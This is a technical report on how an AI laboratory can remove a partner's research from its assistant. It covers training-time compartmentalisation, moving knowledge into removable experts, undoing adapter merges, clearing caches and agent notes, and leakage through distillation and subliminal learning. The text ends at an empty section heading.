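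A model's compute penalty is how much less training the unfiltered baseline would have needed to reach the same loss. On biology, the penalty was 99% for SGTM and 95% and 96% for the two filters. On related subjects that the model was supposed to keep, it was 7% for the weak filter, 38% for SGTM and 67% for the strict filter. On general knowledge, SGTM's penalty was 5 to 6%, while both filtered models did better than the baseline because they had the same amount of training on fewer subjects.

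SGTM's removal was much harder to reverse than approximate unlearning. The researchers fine-tuned each model on an even mixture of biology and other articles until it predicted biology as well as the unfiltered baseline. A model unlearned with RMU, which scrambles the internal signals for forget-set text, needed 13 million biology tokens. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and SGTM models each needed 92 million. Those 92 million tokens are about two-thirds of the biology text in the original training set, which contained about 137 million biology tokens.

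Some of this resistance might have come from SGTM's slightly weaker general ability, so the researchers repeated the test with filtered models from earlier in training, when their loss on general knowledge matched SGTM's. SGTM then took about as long as the weak filter, but its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge had been only superficially removed.

The laboratory's greater difficulty may be using the compartment before it is withdrawn. In the default set-up, the SGTM model had an 85% compute penalty on biology even with its reserved weights still on, so it never became good at the subject. Letting biology text update some of the shared weights reduced this penalty to 30%, and it rose to 88% after the reserved weights were removed. An optimiser team would probably prefer the second version, though it separated biology less thoroughly.

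Both SGTM and GRAM must be chosen before training begins. SGTM's experiments used much smaller models than commercial ones and measured prediction loss, and the researchers describe them as a proof of concept. Neither method makes removal exact, because unlabelled sensitive text can still change weights that remain after removal. But with unreliable labels, LoRA on a supposedly clean base is not exact either. LoRA is better if the laboratory can show that the base trained only on public text from before the partnership began. Otherwise, a method with some absorption is better because it limits the damage from sensitive text the laboratory missed.

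### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

A laboratory that already has a contaminated base model cannot go back and train it with SGTM. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, propose a method for this situation called REX (Relocating into Removable Experts). It works on mixture-of-experts models. Their tests removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, with these steps:

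1. Count how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In every layer, copy the eight experts with the largest difference to make new removable experts, and scale down the originals to weaken what they hold.
2. Train further on both kinds of text. Hazardous text updates only the removable experts, and general text only the originals. General text cannot use the removable experts, and extra loss terms teach the router to send hazardous text to them.
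3. Delete the removable experts and their rows in the router.
4. Apply a light round of RMU to the weights that remain.

The fourth step is necessary because some of the knowledge remains after the first three. The original experts do not forget everything, and the training in step 2 never changes the attention weights or the feed-forward parts that every token uses. The openly released model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B originally scored 83.2% on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the WMDP test, where guessing scores 25%. Deleting the removable experts lowered the score to 62.9%, and the RMU cleanup lowered it to 32.4%. The cleanup therefore accounted for about 30 of the 51 points lost. REX is thus approximate unlearning with a structural step, and it does not guarantee that the resulting model is close to one that never trained on the material.

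Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed. The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy for Qwen3.5, including results for variants of REX that skip some of its steps.

| Model | Before fine-tuning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 84.0 |
| RMU, the strongest competing method before fine-tuning | 44.1 | 78.3 |
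| REX's light RMU alone, no experts deleted | 41.6 | 78.8 |
| Experts deleted, light RMU, then fine-tuned without them | 32.4 | 63.0 |
| Full REX: experts put back for fine-tuning, then deleted | 32.4 | 42.8 |

The full method kept about 80% of its original reduction in accuracy, while the competing RMU model kept about 13%. After fine-tuning, accuracy on the other two models rose from 33.6% to 41.3% (Gemma 4) and from 29.6% to 55.0% (Intern-S2).

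The fourth row is the most relevant to a laboratory that has to withdraw knowledge permanently. The full method does well partly because the removable experts are present during fine-tuning and absorb most of the biology knowledge that it restores. The laboratory would have destroyed those experts when the partnership ended, so any later fine-tuning would happen without them, as in the fourth row. Accuracy there rose to 63.0%, almost exactly the 62.9% that the model scored before the RMU cleanup. The same happened on Intern-S2, where accuracy was 64.3% before the cleanup and 64.6% after fine-tuning without the experts. On these two models, fine-tuning seems to have undone the cleanup but not the effect of the deletion. Gemma 4 was an exception, with 70.2% before the cleanup and only 55.7% after fine-tuning.

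The laboratory could reduce the problem by finishing all planned fine-tuning before it deletes the experts. It would still have to run REX's second step on the optimiser documents, and the contract might forbid that use after the partnership ends. The test also measured only the knowledge that returned by accident, not how quickly someone with some of the optimiser memos could restore the rest.

The separation somewhat reduced the models' general ability. Qwen3.5's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 82.4% to 77.2% before fine-tuning. Across the three models, biology and health subjects accounted for most of the loss, although they make up only 15% of the questions. The laboratory can therefore expect moving out the joint optimiser research to weaken the assistant on ordinary optimisation too.

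### Repairing a contaminated base

The removal is exact only if the laboratory retrains the base model without the stray documents. This requires a complete training run. The laboratory would also have to retrain the remaining adapters, pipeline and architecture, because they were trained against the old base weights.

Retraining also fails if the laboratory filters the data with the same labels that missed the shared code repository, because the new base will contain the same settings. The laboratory therefore has to find the stray copies first, for example by searching the old training text for phrases, figures and project names from the optimiser documents. The lineage record helps with this only if it lists the contents of the general data as well as the compartments.

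Returning to an earlier base takes less computation if the laboratory kept one from before the contamination. It could prepare for this by training on public text first, saving the weights, and only then training on general internal documents. If the internal documents made up 2% of the training tokens, removing a stray memo would mean repeating about 2% of the base training, plus the adapters. However, material introduced late may fit less well with what the model already knows. Roland and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding a subject in a later stage of training harmed abilities from the first stage, although the order made little difference in their own experiments.

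If the laboratory has no clean earlier version of the base model and cannot afford to train a new one, it has to use approximate unlearning on the base. This is quick, but the knowledge may return, and it would then return for everyone who uses the assistant. Unlearning also changes the base weights that every adapter relies on, so the laboratory would need to test the other compartments' adapters afterwards and perhaps retrain them.

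A reasonable compromise is to apply approximate unlearning now and exclude the stray documents when the laboratory next trains a base model. AI laboratories replace their base models regularly, so exact removal may require little more than searching for stray copies and waiting for the next model, if the contract with the partner allows the delay.

### What the model can work out from what it keeps

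Even a clean base model can help an engineer recover a deleted result. Suppose the architecture compartment records that the production network has five billion weights, and the base model knows the published formula for the learning rate. An assistant with only the architecture adapter loaded can combine the two and recommend a learning rate of 0.00032, close to the partner's deleted value of 0.00029. A question that requires two facts is called multi-hop, and one that requires a single fact is called single-hop.

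*Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) describes a stricter aim called deep unlearning, in which nobody can infer the target fact from what the model retains. The usual unlearning benchmarks test whether the model still recalls the target and still performs well on other material, but not whether the target can be reconstructed from related facts. Earlier studies that did check this, some by applying deduction rules to a fixed set of facts, found that erased facts could still be recovered through logical connections and paraphrases.

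Deep unlearning traces a fact back to the facts that support it, whereas knowledge editing usually involves changing one fact and checking whether its consequences change too. The partner's learning rate can be inferred from the published formula and the size of the network. To block that inference, the laboratory would have to remove one of these facts, but it is entitled to both because the formula is public and the network's size belongs to a different compartment.

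*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tested how well unlearned models resist this kind of question. It applied three recovery methods that gave the model no new knowledge and measured how many removed facts came back. On most of the models tested, recovery was higher on multi-hop questions than on single-hop ones for five unlearning methods, including gradient ascent, NPO and RMU. The paper suggests that these methods block the direct route to a fact but leave the network of related knowledge intact.

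This evidence comes from approximate unlearning, in which the target fact may still be in the weights, so the recovery rates probably reflect both inference and incomplete removal. After the laboratory deletes an adapter from a clean base, inference is the only way left to recover the fact. An engineer who asks the right sequence of questions could still get close to the partner's result, but fine-tuning on unrelated data would not bring back the partner's exact figure.

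A clean build would allow the same inferences. Widening the forget set would block some of them, but it is hard to know where to stop. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that exact forget and retain sets are difficult to define when related information is spread over many training examples, as it is for a well-known celebrity. Similarly, Roland and colleagues note that if the abilities to remove overlap substantially with the ones to keep, a clean separation may be impossible with any method.

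People can also supply the missing knowledge themselves. *Beyond Data Filtering* acknowledges that its method, like data filtering, does not stop someone from putting the removed information into a prompt. An engineer who kept one optimiser memo could paste it into the assistant and get competent help with it, because the base model keeps its general skill at mathematics and code. The laboratory can limit this by collecting old copies of the memos and by restricting who may load the pipeline and architecture adapters together. It would also help to state in the contract whether working out a similar result from public papers counts as using the joint research.

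## What if the adapter has been merged into other weights?

Deleting the optimiser adapter removes the joint research only while the adapter is a separate file. If an engineer has added its correction to the base weights, the merged model also contains the research, and deleting the file does not change that model. The laboratory's next step depends on whether it kept the original base weights and whether anyone trained the merged model further.

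### Why engineers merge adapters

Merging adds the adapter's correction, (α/r)BA, to each matrix W once and stores the sum. People merge adapters mainly for speed, because merging avoids the extra multiplications that a separate adapter requires in every adapted layer for every token. The merged model runs as fast as the base model and is an ordinary model file, so any software that can run the base can load it.

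Engineers also merge to combine skills. They could instead run several specialised models on each question and pool the answers, but the compute required grows in proportion to the number of models, as Fanì and Ersoy (2026) point out in *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models*. If they add all the specialists' corrections to one set of weights, running the result takes no more compute than running a single model.

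### Merged copies beside an intact base

A merge is easiest to undo when the engineer merged the adapter into a copy of the base model and left the original unchanged. The laboratory doesn't have to subtract the adapter from the merged weights. It can delete the adapter and the merged copy and go back to the original, though finding every copy is difficult.

*MLUBench* (Li, Chi and colleagues, 2026) shows how such copies arise in normal use. It describes a system for models that answer questions about images, in which each adapter handles one group of removal requests. When a question needs an adapter, the system merges it into a copy of the base model and caches the merged model for later questions of the same kind. Without the cache, users would wait for the merge each time, which took about four seconds even with the adapter already in memory.

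The adapters in that system teach the model to refuse questions, so a forgotten cached copy would do little harm. In the laboratory's assistant, the same kind of cache would hold the optimiser research. An administrator could delete the adapter file while merged copies stayed in memory on every machine running the assistant. If the assistant also merged combinations of adapters for staff with access to several compartments, three compartments would allow seven merged models, four of which would contain the optimiser adapter. Ten compartments would allow 1,023 merged models, 512 of which would contain it.

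Merged copies are also easy to overlook because they look like any other model. Li and colleagues' adapters averaged about 170 megabytes, whereas a model with seven billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, with or without a merged adapter. Engineers may also have made compressed versions or backups of a merged copy. Anyone who has the base weights can subtract them from an old merged copy and recover the adapter's correction almost exactly, so each of these copies counts as a copy of the secret. The lineage record therefore needs an entry for every merge, including automatic ones.

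### Undoing a merge by subtraction

If the engineer overwrote the base weights W with the merged ones and kept no copy, the laboratory can compute (α/r)BA again and subtract it, as long as the adapter still exists. With exact arithmetic this would return W, but computers store each weight with a limited number of digits and round after every operation, so the result may differ slightly from W.

Many models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The closest values it can represent on either side of 1.0 are 0.99609375 and 1.0078125. Suppose a base weight is 1.0 and the adapter adds 0.003. The sum, 1.003, rounds to 1.0, so the merge leaves the weight unchanged. Subtracting 0.003 to undo the merge gives 0.997, which rounds to 0.99609375. The result is wrong by about 0.0039, more than the 0.003 the adapter was meant to add.

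Most weights are recovered exactly, because the second rounding usually undoes the first. If the base weight is 1.5 and the correction is 0.005, the merge stores 1.5078125, and subtraction gives 1.5028125, which rounds back to 1.5. Errors appear where the gap between storable values changes, which happens at every power of two. At 1.0, for example, the gap below is half the gap above. An adapter that makes a small weight several times larger can push it across one or more of these boundaries.

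The remaining errors depend on the adapter, so the result does not meet the definition of exact unlearning. In the first example, someone with the original base could tell from the value 0.99609375 that the adapter had raised this weight, because a lowered weight would have come back to exactly 1.0. The errors are probably far too small and scattered to reproduce an optimiser memo, but the laboratory would have to argue that point, which it would not have to do with a clean base.

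Quantisation can stop subtraction from removing the adapter's effect. Suppose the engineer merged at full precision and then saved the model in a 4-bit format whose values are 0.1 apart. A base weight of 0.32 plus a correction of 0.04 is 0.36, which the format stores as 0.4. Subtracting 0.04 and saving again still gives 0.4, although the clean base weight would have been stored as 0.3. Subtraction has removed none of the adapter's effect on this weight, and rounding has increased that effect from 0.04 to 0.1. PEFT, Hugging Face's widely used adapter library, can unmerge an adapter, but it warns that rounding may change the model's output when the weights are in 8-bit or 4-bit form.

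The laboratory can avoid subtracting the adapter from the merged weights by restoring the base model from an archive, or by downloading it again if it is public. The archive takes only fourteen gigabytes of storage.

### Training after the merge

If anyone has trained the merged model, subtracting the adapter fails even with exact arithmetic. A model with a single weight w shows why. Let the loss be (w − 2)²/2, so its gradient is w − 2, and let each training step subtract half the gradient from w. The base weight is 1 and the adapter adds 0.5.

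In the clean build, training starts at 1, where the gradient is −1, and one step moves the weight to 1.5. In the merged model, training starts at 1.5, where the gradient is −0.5, and one step moves the weight to 1.75. Subtracting the adapter's 0.5 leaves 1.25, which is 0.25 short of the clean result. The merged adapter reduced the gradient, so the training step was smaller, and subtracting the adapter does not make up the difference.

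| Training steps after the merge | Clean build | Merged and trained | Merged and trained, adapter subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.500 | 1.750 | 1.250 |
| 2 | 1.750 | 1.875 | 1.375 |
| 3 | 1.875 | 1.938 | 1.438 |
| 10 | 1.999 | 2.000 | 1.500 |

From the second step on, subtracting the adapter gives a worse match to the clean build than leaving the merged model alone. Further training makes the adapter's influence fade in this example, but only because the loss has a single lowest point, which both the merged model and the clean build approach. A language model's loss does not have a single lowest point, so a merged adapter can steer later training towards weights that a clean build would never have reached.

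An engineer might merge the optimiser adapter into the base in spring and fine-tune the result on general internal documents in summer. Even if none of those documents mention optimisers, every update is computed on weights that contain the joint research. The only exact remedy is to return to the weights saved before the merge and repeat the later training without the adapter, which requires the saved weights, the summer documents and the training settings. The laboratory must also retrain any adapter trained on the merged weights, because such an adapter breaks the independence conditions.

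Every training run after the merge adds to the work that has to be repeated. A laboratory can avoid this by merging only as the last step before deploying a model and never training a merged copy. If it has lost the weights from before the merge, its remaining option is approximate unlearning.

### Merging many parts so that one can come out

Some organisations may want to merge hundreds of parts into one model and still be able to remove any of them. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025) designed a method for this in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*. They fine-tuned the same pretrained model separately on up to 2,500 small datasets, called tasks, such as one person's online comments or questions about one invented author. For each task, they recorded how much fine-tuning changed each weight. They then added the changes from all the tasks into one total and discarded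 the individual changes. To remove a task, they repeat its fine-tuning, which gives the same changes again, and subtract them from the total.

If 500 people withdrew their data one after another, this method would require training on about 500 tasks in all, compared with about 125,000 for retraining a joint model each time. But the repeated run must match the original exactly, so it needs the same random seed, deterministic GPU operations, and the same hardware and software. It also needs the data, so the laboratory's staff would have to train on the optimiser documents again to remove them, which the contract might forbid. Keeping the adapter file until the removal avoids both problems.

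Rounding also means that subtracting one change from a total of 500 may not give exactly the same result as adding up the other 499, because each addition rounds a slightly different number. In 32-bit arithmetic, a single rounding shifts the total by less than one part in ten million. A laboratory could eliminate this error by storing every change as a whole number of tiny units, since computers add and subtract whole numbers exactly.

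A more serious drawback of plain addition is that the changes interfere with one another. When Kuo and colleagues merged the changes for 200 invented authors, the model gave the correct answers a probability of 11.1%, the same as before any fine-tuning. Earlier methods repair this with a mask for each task that marks which weights of the total to use. One of them, TALL-masks, keeps a weight if the task's own change is large compared with the combined change from all the others, so every mask depends on everyone's data. Removing one of 500 tasks therefore requires recomputing the other 499 masks and, because the individual changes are gone, fine-tuning 499 models again. At 20 steps each, that takes 9,980 steps, compared with 20 for plain addition.

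TIES-merging, which chooses one direction for each weight and drops the changes that go the other way, has a similar problem. Suppose the optimiser adapter moves a weight by +0.3, the pipeline adapter by +0.1 and the architecture adapter by −0.2. The upward changes are larger in total, so the merge keeps +0.3 and +0.1 and drops −0.2. Subtracting the optimiser's change leaves +0.1, but a merge made without the optimiser adapter would have kept −0.2.

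Before any training, SIFT-Masks, the method of Kuo and colleagues, randomly assigns each weight a direction, up or down. During fine-tuning, it resets any change against that direction to zero, and the mask marks the changes that remain. Each task's mask therefore depends only on the random directions and that task's data, so the operator can remove a task by subtracting its changes and discarding its mask. With 200 authors, the model gave the correct answers a probability of 95.7%, compared with 50.3% for TALL-masks.

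The researchers also compared SIFT-Masks with approximate unlearning, using a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights and a collection of BBC articles, with one adapter per article. After the removals, they scored answers about the remaining articles by their overlap with the correct answers. A model retrained without the removed articles scored 55.0, SIFT-Masks 48.6, and the better of two approximate methods 40.5. The 6.4-point gap between retraining and SIFT-Masks is roughly the loss from merging in this test.

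The laboratory has too few adapters to need merging on this scale to save storage. In the largest experiment, 2,500 separate LoRA adapters took up 95 gigabytes and reached 86% accuracy at guessing which forum a comment came from, while SIFT-Masks reached 82% with about 3 gigabytes. Three adapters of that size would take up only 114 megabytes. If the laboratory keeps them all, it can also undo any merge, however complicated the recipe, by rerunning the recipe on the original base with the adapters that remain.

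Testing what a merged model can do is a poor way to find out which adapters went into it. In *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) merged adapters that each made a model forget a different target. When they left one adapter out, the model still partly failed the questions about that adapter's target, because the other adapters' effects overlapped with its own. Compartment adapters supply knowledge instead of hiding it, but their effects could overlap too, so a merged model that answers some questions about optimisers may or may not contain the optimiser adapter.

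### Shared layers that average several experts

A merge can also be partial. Fanì and Ersoy propose DUME, which combines several separately fine-tuned models into one mixture-of-experts model without further training. It keeps each model's feed-forward networks as separate experts and averages all the other weights, including the attention layers. Deleting one model's feed-forward networks therefore leaves its contribution to the averaged weights in place.

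With simple averaging, the operator can take it out. If D models went into the average θ̄ and the removed model's weights are θ_d, the new average is:

θ̄_new = (Dθ̄ − θ_d)/(D − 1)

Suppose three models have the values 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one weight, so the average is 0.5. Removing the third model gives the average of the other two, (3 × 0.5 − 0.8)/2 = 0.35. An operator who deletes only the expert leaves the weight at 0.5. Fanì and Ersoy tested both keeping and updating the average, and suggest keeping it when perfect unlearning is not required. The optimiser contract requires perfect unlearning, so the laboratory would have to update the average, preferably by recomputing it from the remaining models to avoid rounding errors.

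The subject must also be removed from the router. DUME computes the router with ridge regression, a formula that finds the best-fitting weights in one calculation from two running totals. The totals are built from the signals that sample texts from each subject produce just before the router, and from each text's subject label. Removing a subject means subtracting its share of the totals and applying the formula again.

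That is not quite enough for an exact result, because the signals pass through the averaged layers first, so the remaining subjects' shares also depended on the removed expert. After updating the average, the laboratory should run the remaining subjects' sample texts through the model again and rebuild the totals. This takes no training and little text. In one experiment with models of about three billion weights, 20 samples per subject gave over 99% of the average performance that 820 samples gave.

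Freezing the shared layers avoids the problem. Fanì and Ersoy also tried training only the feed-forward networks of each model, which leaves all the other weights identical to the common starting model, so they don't need averaging. They scored the combined model against each separately trained specialist on its own subject, with 100 meaning an equal result. With models of 115 million weights, the average score was 98.5 with frozen layers and 96.7 without. With one billion weights, the scores were 92.6 and 92.7, respectively. In these two tests, confining each subject to weights that the operator can later delete therefore lowered the average score by at most 0.1 points.

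## What survives in saved outputs and in models trained on them?

Suppose an engineer last spring asked the assistant, which had the optimiser adapter loaded, for a peak learning rate for a five-billion-weight model. The assistant recommended 0.00029, the partner's result, and explained how to raise the rate to that peak and lower it afterwards. The laboratory has since destroyed every copy of the adapter, including the merged ones. The answer still exists. The serving machines saved it, the engineer used it, and a later model may have trained on it.

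### Where one answer goes

A research organisation would typically hold the answer in several places.

| Place | Form | Who can reach it | How to clear it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix cache | Internal signals, not text | Administrators of the serving machines | Empty the cache or restart the machines |
| Response cache | Readable text | Anyone whose question matches the stored one | Delete the entries made with the adapter loaded |
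| Chat logs | Readable text | The engineer, administrators, staff who review chats | Delete the logs and their backups |
| Agents' notes | Readable text and a search index | Every agent and user sharing the notes | Delete the notes and everything derived from them |
| Code and settings files | Often a bare number | Everyone with access to the code | Change the value and purge old versions |
| Reports | Readable text | Every recipient | Edit or recall each copy |

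To process a prompt, each layer of the model computes lists of numbers for every token, and later tokens draw on those lists. A prefix cache saves computation by keeping the lists from one prompt and reusing them for another that begins with the same passage, such as the assistant's standing instructions. However, the adapter changes the lists. If the serving program looked them up by text alone, it could process a request that has no adapter using lists computed earlier with the optimiser adapter loaded. The base model would then continue from numbers shaped by the joint research.

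The cache's lookup key therefore has to identify the adapter as well as the text, and it has to change when the laboratory retrains an adapter under the same name. An engineer can test this by sending a prompt with the adapter loaded, sending it again without the adapter, and comparing the second set of next-token probabilities with those from a freshly restarted machine without the adapter. Emptying the cache requires only some recomputation, so the laboratory can do it as soon as it stops loading the adapter.

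A response cache is more dangerous because it stores finished answers and returns them without running the model. The laboratory's assistant could still recommend 0.00029 after the adapter is deleted. If the cache matches questions without checking permissions, it could also give the answer to an engineer who never had access to the compartment. Recording which adapters were loaded for each entry solves both problems.

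Chat logs are easy to delete unless the laboratory has to keep them. A court can order a company to preserve records relevant to a lawsuit, and the partnership contract may require records that would settle a dispute over who invented what. The laboratory can then move the logs to an archive that only its lawyers can open, which keeps them out of the assistant's search tool and out of training data. This restricts access to the knowledge without deleting it, and the laboratory should tell the partner that. If an outside company stores the logs, its confirmation of deletion does not prove that they are gone, as Xu and colleagues point out.

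The settings file is the hardest to find, because nothing connects the number 0.00029 to the optimiser compartment. Searching for the number would find it there, but would miss a script that computes the rate from an adjusted version of the published formula. Version-control software also keeps earlier versions, so changing the value leaves the old one in the file's history.

### Agents that read their own notes

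An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and can use tools such as search. Many agents keep notes from one session to the next, because the model's weights do not change during a conversation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Unlearning*, describe a problem they call backflow. If a developer removes a fact only from the weights, the agent can read it in its notes, use it and write it down again. If the developer clears only the notes, the agent can produce the fact from its weights and save it in a new note.

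Wang and colleagues' method keeps a graph that links each note to the summaries and reflections made from it. To remove a note, the system adds its identifier to a blocklist that every search checks, follows the links to the derived items, and deletes those with no other source. It then trains the model to answer questions about the removed material as a randomly initialised network would. On medical examination questions, they report a 24.8% improvement in privacy with accuracy above 90%.

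A shared summary can retain information from a deleted note. The formal definition requires removing everything that depends on that note, but the procedure keeps an item if other notes still support it. If an agent summarised five conversations about a training run and one contained the optimiser answer, the procedure could keep the summary with that answer, 0.00029, still in it. The laboratory should have the agent write a new summary from the other four conversations, without the optimiser adapter.

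Wang and colleagues clear the notes before retraining the model so that it does not learn the fact from them. With adapters, the laboratory should stop loading the adapter before clearing the notes, because an agent that still has the adapter can keep writing new notes while staff clear the old ones. Deleting an adapter involves no training, so the remaining notes cannot affect the weights during the removal.

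Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, measured how stored notes change the results of approximate unlearning. They used three methods to remove ten of TOFU's 200 invented authors from two models with eight billion weights each. They asked the models about the removed and remaining authors, with and without a program that retrieves relevant notes. They scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlapped with the correct answer.

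One Qwen model scored 43.6 on the removed authors before unlearning, 16.8 afterwards, and 30.1 when it also had the notes. The notes raised this score for five of the six unlearned models. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers removed from the weights, but according to a caption in their paper, the notes contained no record of the removed authors. The averages fit this, because the notes raised scores by about 22 points on the remaining authors and by only 4 on the removed ones. Notes about other authors may have shown the model how to phrase an answer, which could raise its score because a wrong answer in the right style shares some words with the correct one.

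The experiment is better evidence that testing a model alone poorly predicts how the complete system will perform. The same Qwen model scored lowest of the three Qwen models on questions about the removed authors when tested alone. It scored highest, at 36.9, when it had both the notes and a search tool, although it used the tool for only 0.5% of those questions.

It is also unclear what exact removal would mean for an agent's notes. Xu and colleagues suggest comparing against a replay of the system's history without the event to be removed. But the engineer who received 0.00029 probably ran experiments at that rate and asked follow-up questions because of it, and these would not have happened without the event. A simpler policy is to delete every note written while the adapter was loaded and every note derived from those notes. This removes more than necessary, but nobody has to judge which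 notes contain the secret.

### How an answer becomes part of another model

The laboratory might train its next model on its chat logs, reports and code, because they show how its staff work. Training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, is called distillation. Developers usually do this to get a smaller model that performs nearly as well as a large one.

In hard distillation, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In soft distillation, the student also has access to the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token, and training reduces the difference between the two models. A common measure of that difference at one position is:

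L = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v))

Here q(v) and p(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. L is zero only when the two agree on every token. Suppose each learning rate were a single token, and the teacher, with the optimiser adapter loaded, gave 0.00029 a probability of 70% and 0.00032 a probability of 20%. A student that matched the teacher perfectly would give the same probabilities. Deleting the teacher's adapter would not change the student's weights, so the student would still produce the partner's result.

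Training on saved answers is hard distillation, even if the laboratory doesn't call it that. A model might learn nothing usable from one copy of one answer, but a year of conversations with the optimiser team would repeat the same results in many different words.

### What passes from teacher to student

Students pick up much less of a teacher's exact wording than of its general ability. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, trained a teacher with 12 billion weights on a million web passages, then trained two models with 1.4 billion weights on the same passages, one in the ordinary way and one by soft distillation. They counted a passage as memorised if a model, given its first 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly. The teacher memorised 0.33% of passages, the ordinary small model 0.17% and the student 0.07%.

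The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that the ordinary small model had not. The student reproduced 18 of these, and a student trained by hard distillation reproduced 50. The laboratory's saved answers are text, so training a model on them would be hard distillation, the riskier method.

The students' general ability improved more. In the OLMo-2 family, the loss on new text was 3.41 for the teacher, 3.67 for the ordinary small model and 3.44 for the student. That student had memorised 0.09% of the passages, compared with 8.90% for its teacher. In the first family, the student made up only about a sixth of the gap between the ordinary small model and the teacher. Still, this pattern is bad for the laboratory, because skill at choosing optimiser settings is worth more than the wording of the memos.

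The passages that students memorised tended to be easy to compress, which usually means repetitive. Before distillation, Borkar and colleagues could identify these passages almost perfectly from their compressibility and the teacher's perplexity. When they removed the 706 passages that the student had memorised and repeated the distillation, the new student memorised only four. Tables of training settings are repetitive too, so a laboratory might remove many of the riskiest passages this way, but the filter would not catch advice that the assistant had phrased differently each time.

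A student can also carry traces of the teacher's training data without reproducing any of it. A membership inference test estimates whether a model was trained on a particular text, usually from how confidently the model predicts it. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) found in *Students Parrot Their Teachers* that distillation alone gave the teacher's data only limited protection from such tests. Their tests could succeed even when nobody had queried the teacher on its training examples, as long as the queries included inputs whose predictions depended strongly on those examples.

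In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student language model can reveal which examples its teacher trained on, even when the student was distilled on different data. They split 11,000 instructions and answers in half, trained the teacher on one half, and distilled students on the other half by six methods. They then ran tests on the students to distinguish 1,000 of the teacher's private training examples from 1,000 held-out ones. The AUC, which measures how well a test ranks private examples above held-out ones, reached 0.83 in one case, where guessing gives 0.5. For every distillation method, at least one test scored 0.60 or higher on the largest GPT-2 student, and at least one scored 0.64 or higher on the largest student from another family.

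Smaller students leaked less, with the average AUC across the GPT-2 students falling from 0.61 at 774 million weights to 0.58 at 124 million. The tests were also too weak to settle many individual cases. When allowed to wrongly flag 5% of the held-out examples, they found on average only about 7% of the private ones in the largest GPT-2 student. Zhang and colleagues also report that students memorised as many tokens as the teacher on 11.35% of the examples. This figure is hard to compare with the 18 passages out of 1,955 because it is based on how many tokens each model reproduced and does not require a long exact match.

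Secrets can reach a student model without any adapter. In on-policy distillation, the student writes an answer and the teacher gives its own next-token probabilities at each step. Developers may show the teacher a reference answer that the student never sees. The laboratory might, for example, put optimiser memos in the teacher's prompt while the teacher corrects a student's proposals for training runs.

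Lu, Patterson and colleagues (2026), in *Leaky Students*, developed a test for this case. For each record, the tester samples eight answers from the student. For every token in them, the tester compares the student's probability with those from eight reference models that trained without the record:

d = log p_student − max log p_reference

A positive d means that the student assigned the token a higher probability than every reference model did. The test gives positive values full weight and negative values a small weight, then averages over the tokens. In one experiment with mathematics problems, only about 7% of the tokens had a positive d, which helps explain why tests that average over the whole answer did poorly.

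Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, the new test had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing test on each student. A tester needs the record itself, the teacher, the training settings and similar data for the reference models, so the test can only confirm suspicions about records the tester holds. The laboratory's former partner already has the joint documents, which would be the hardest of these for an outsider to obtain.

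### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Research on subliminal learning suggests that removing every output that mentions optimisers may not solve the laboratory's problem. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers instruct a teacher model to love cats, then ask it only to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a student model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than before.

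The effect depends on the details of training. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned students on 10,000 lists each, mostly with LoRA adapters of different ranks. Transfer was weak at very low and very high ranks and strongest in between, at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles. It disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights. They found no transfer for dolphins at any rank, or with the Llama 3.1 model they tried.

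The preference also appeared mostly when the system prompt matched the one used in training. One group of students was trained on lists from a teacher that loved wolves, with Qwen's default system prompt in place. At rank 32, they named wolves in 50.4% of their answers under the same prompt but in only 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before fine-tuning. In a related experiment, switching off the student's adapter only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. Other researchers had found that the signal is in the tokens where teacher and student would make different predictions, and that ignoring those tokens during training eliminates it.

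Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. Their evidence is convincing for the open models they tested, but Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in OpenAI models fine-tuned through a service whose training procedure is not public. Nief and colleagues tested simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, tree or band, so their results do not show whether more complex traits, or a fact like a learning-rate schedule, could be transmitted under the same conditions.

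The laboratory seems to face a greater risk when it trains a new compartment adapter than when it trains a new base model. Suppose it trained a pipeline adapter on outputs that the assistant produced with the optimiser adapter loaded, after removing everything about optimisers from those outputs. This would be LoRA training, probably with the same standing instructions that the assistant uses every day. The pipeline adapter might inherit a preference for one family of optimisers, and a tester who used different instructions could miss it. Training a new base model adjusts all the weights, and Nief and colleagues found no transfer in that setting.

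### Distilling a model after unlearning

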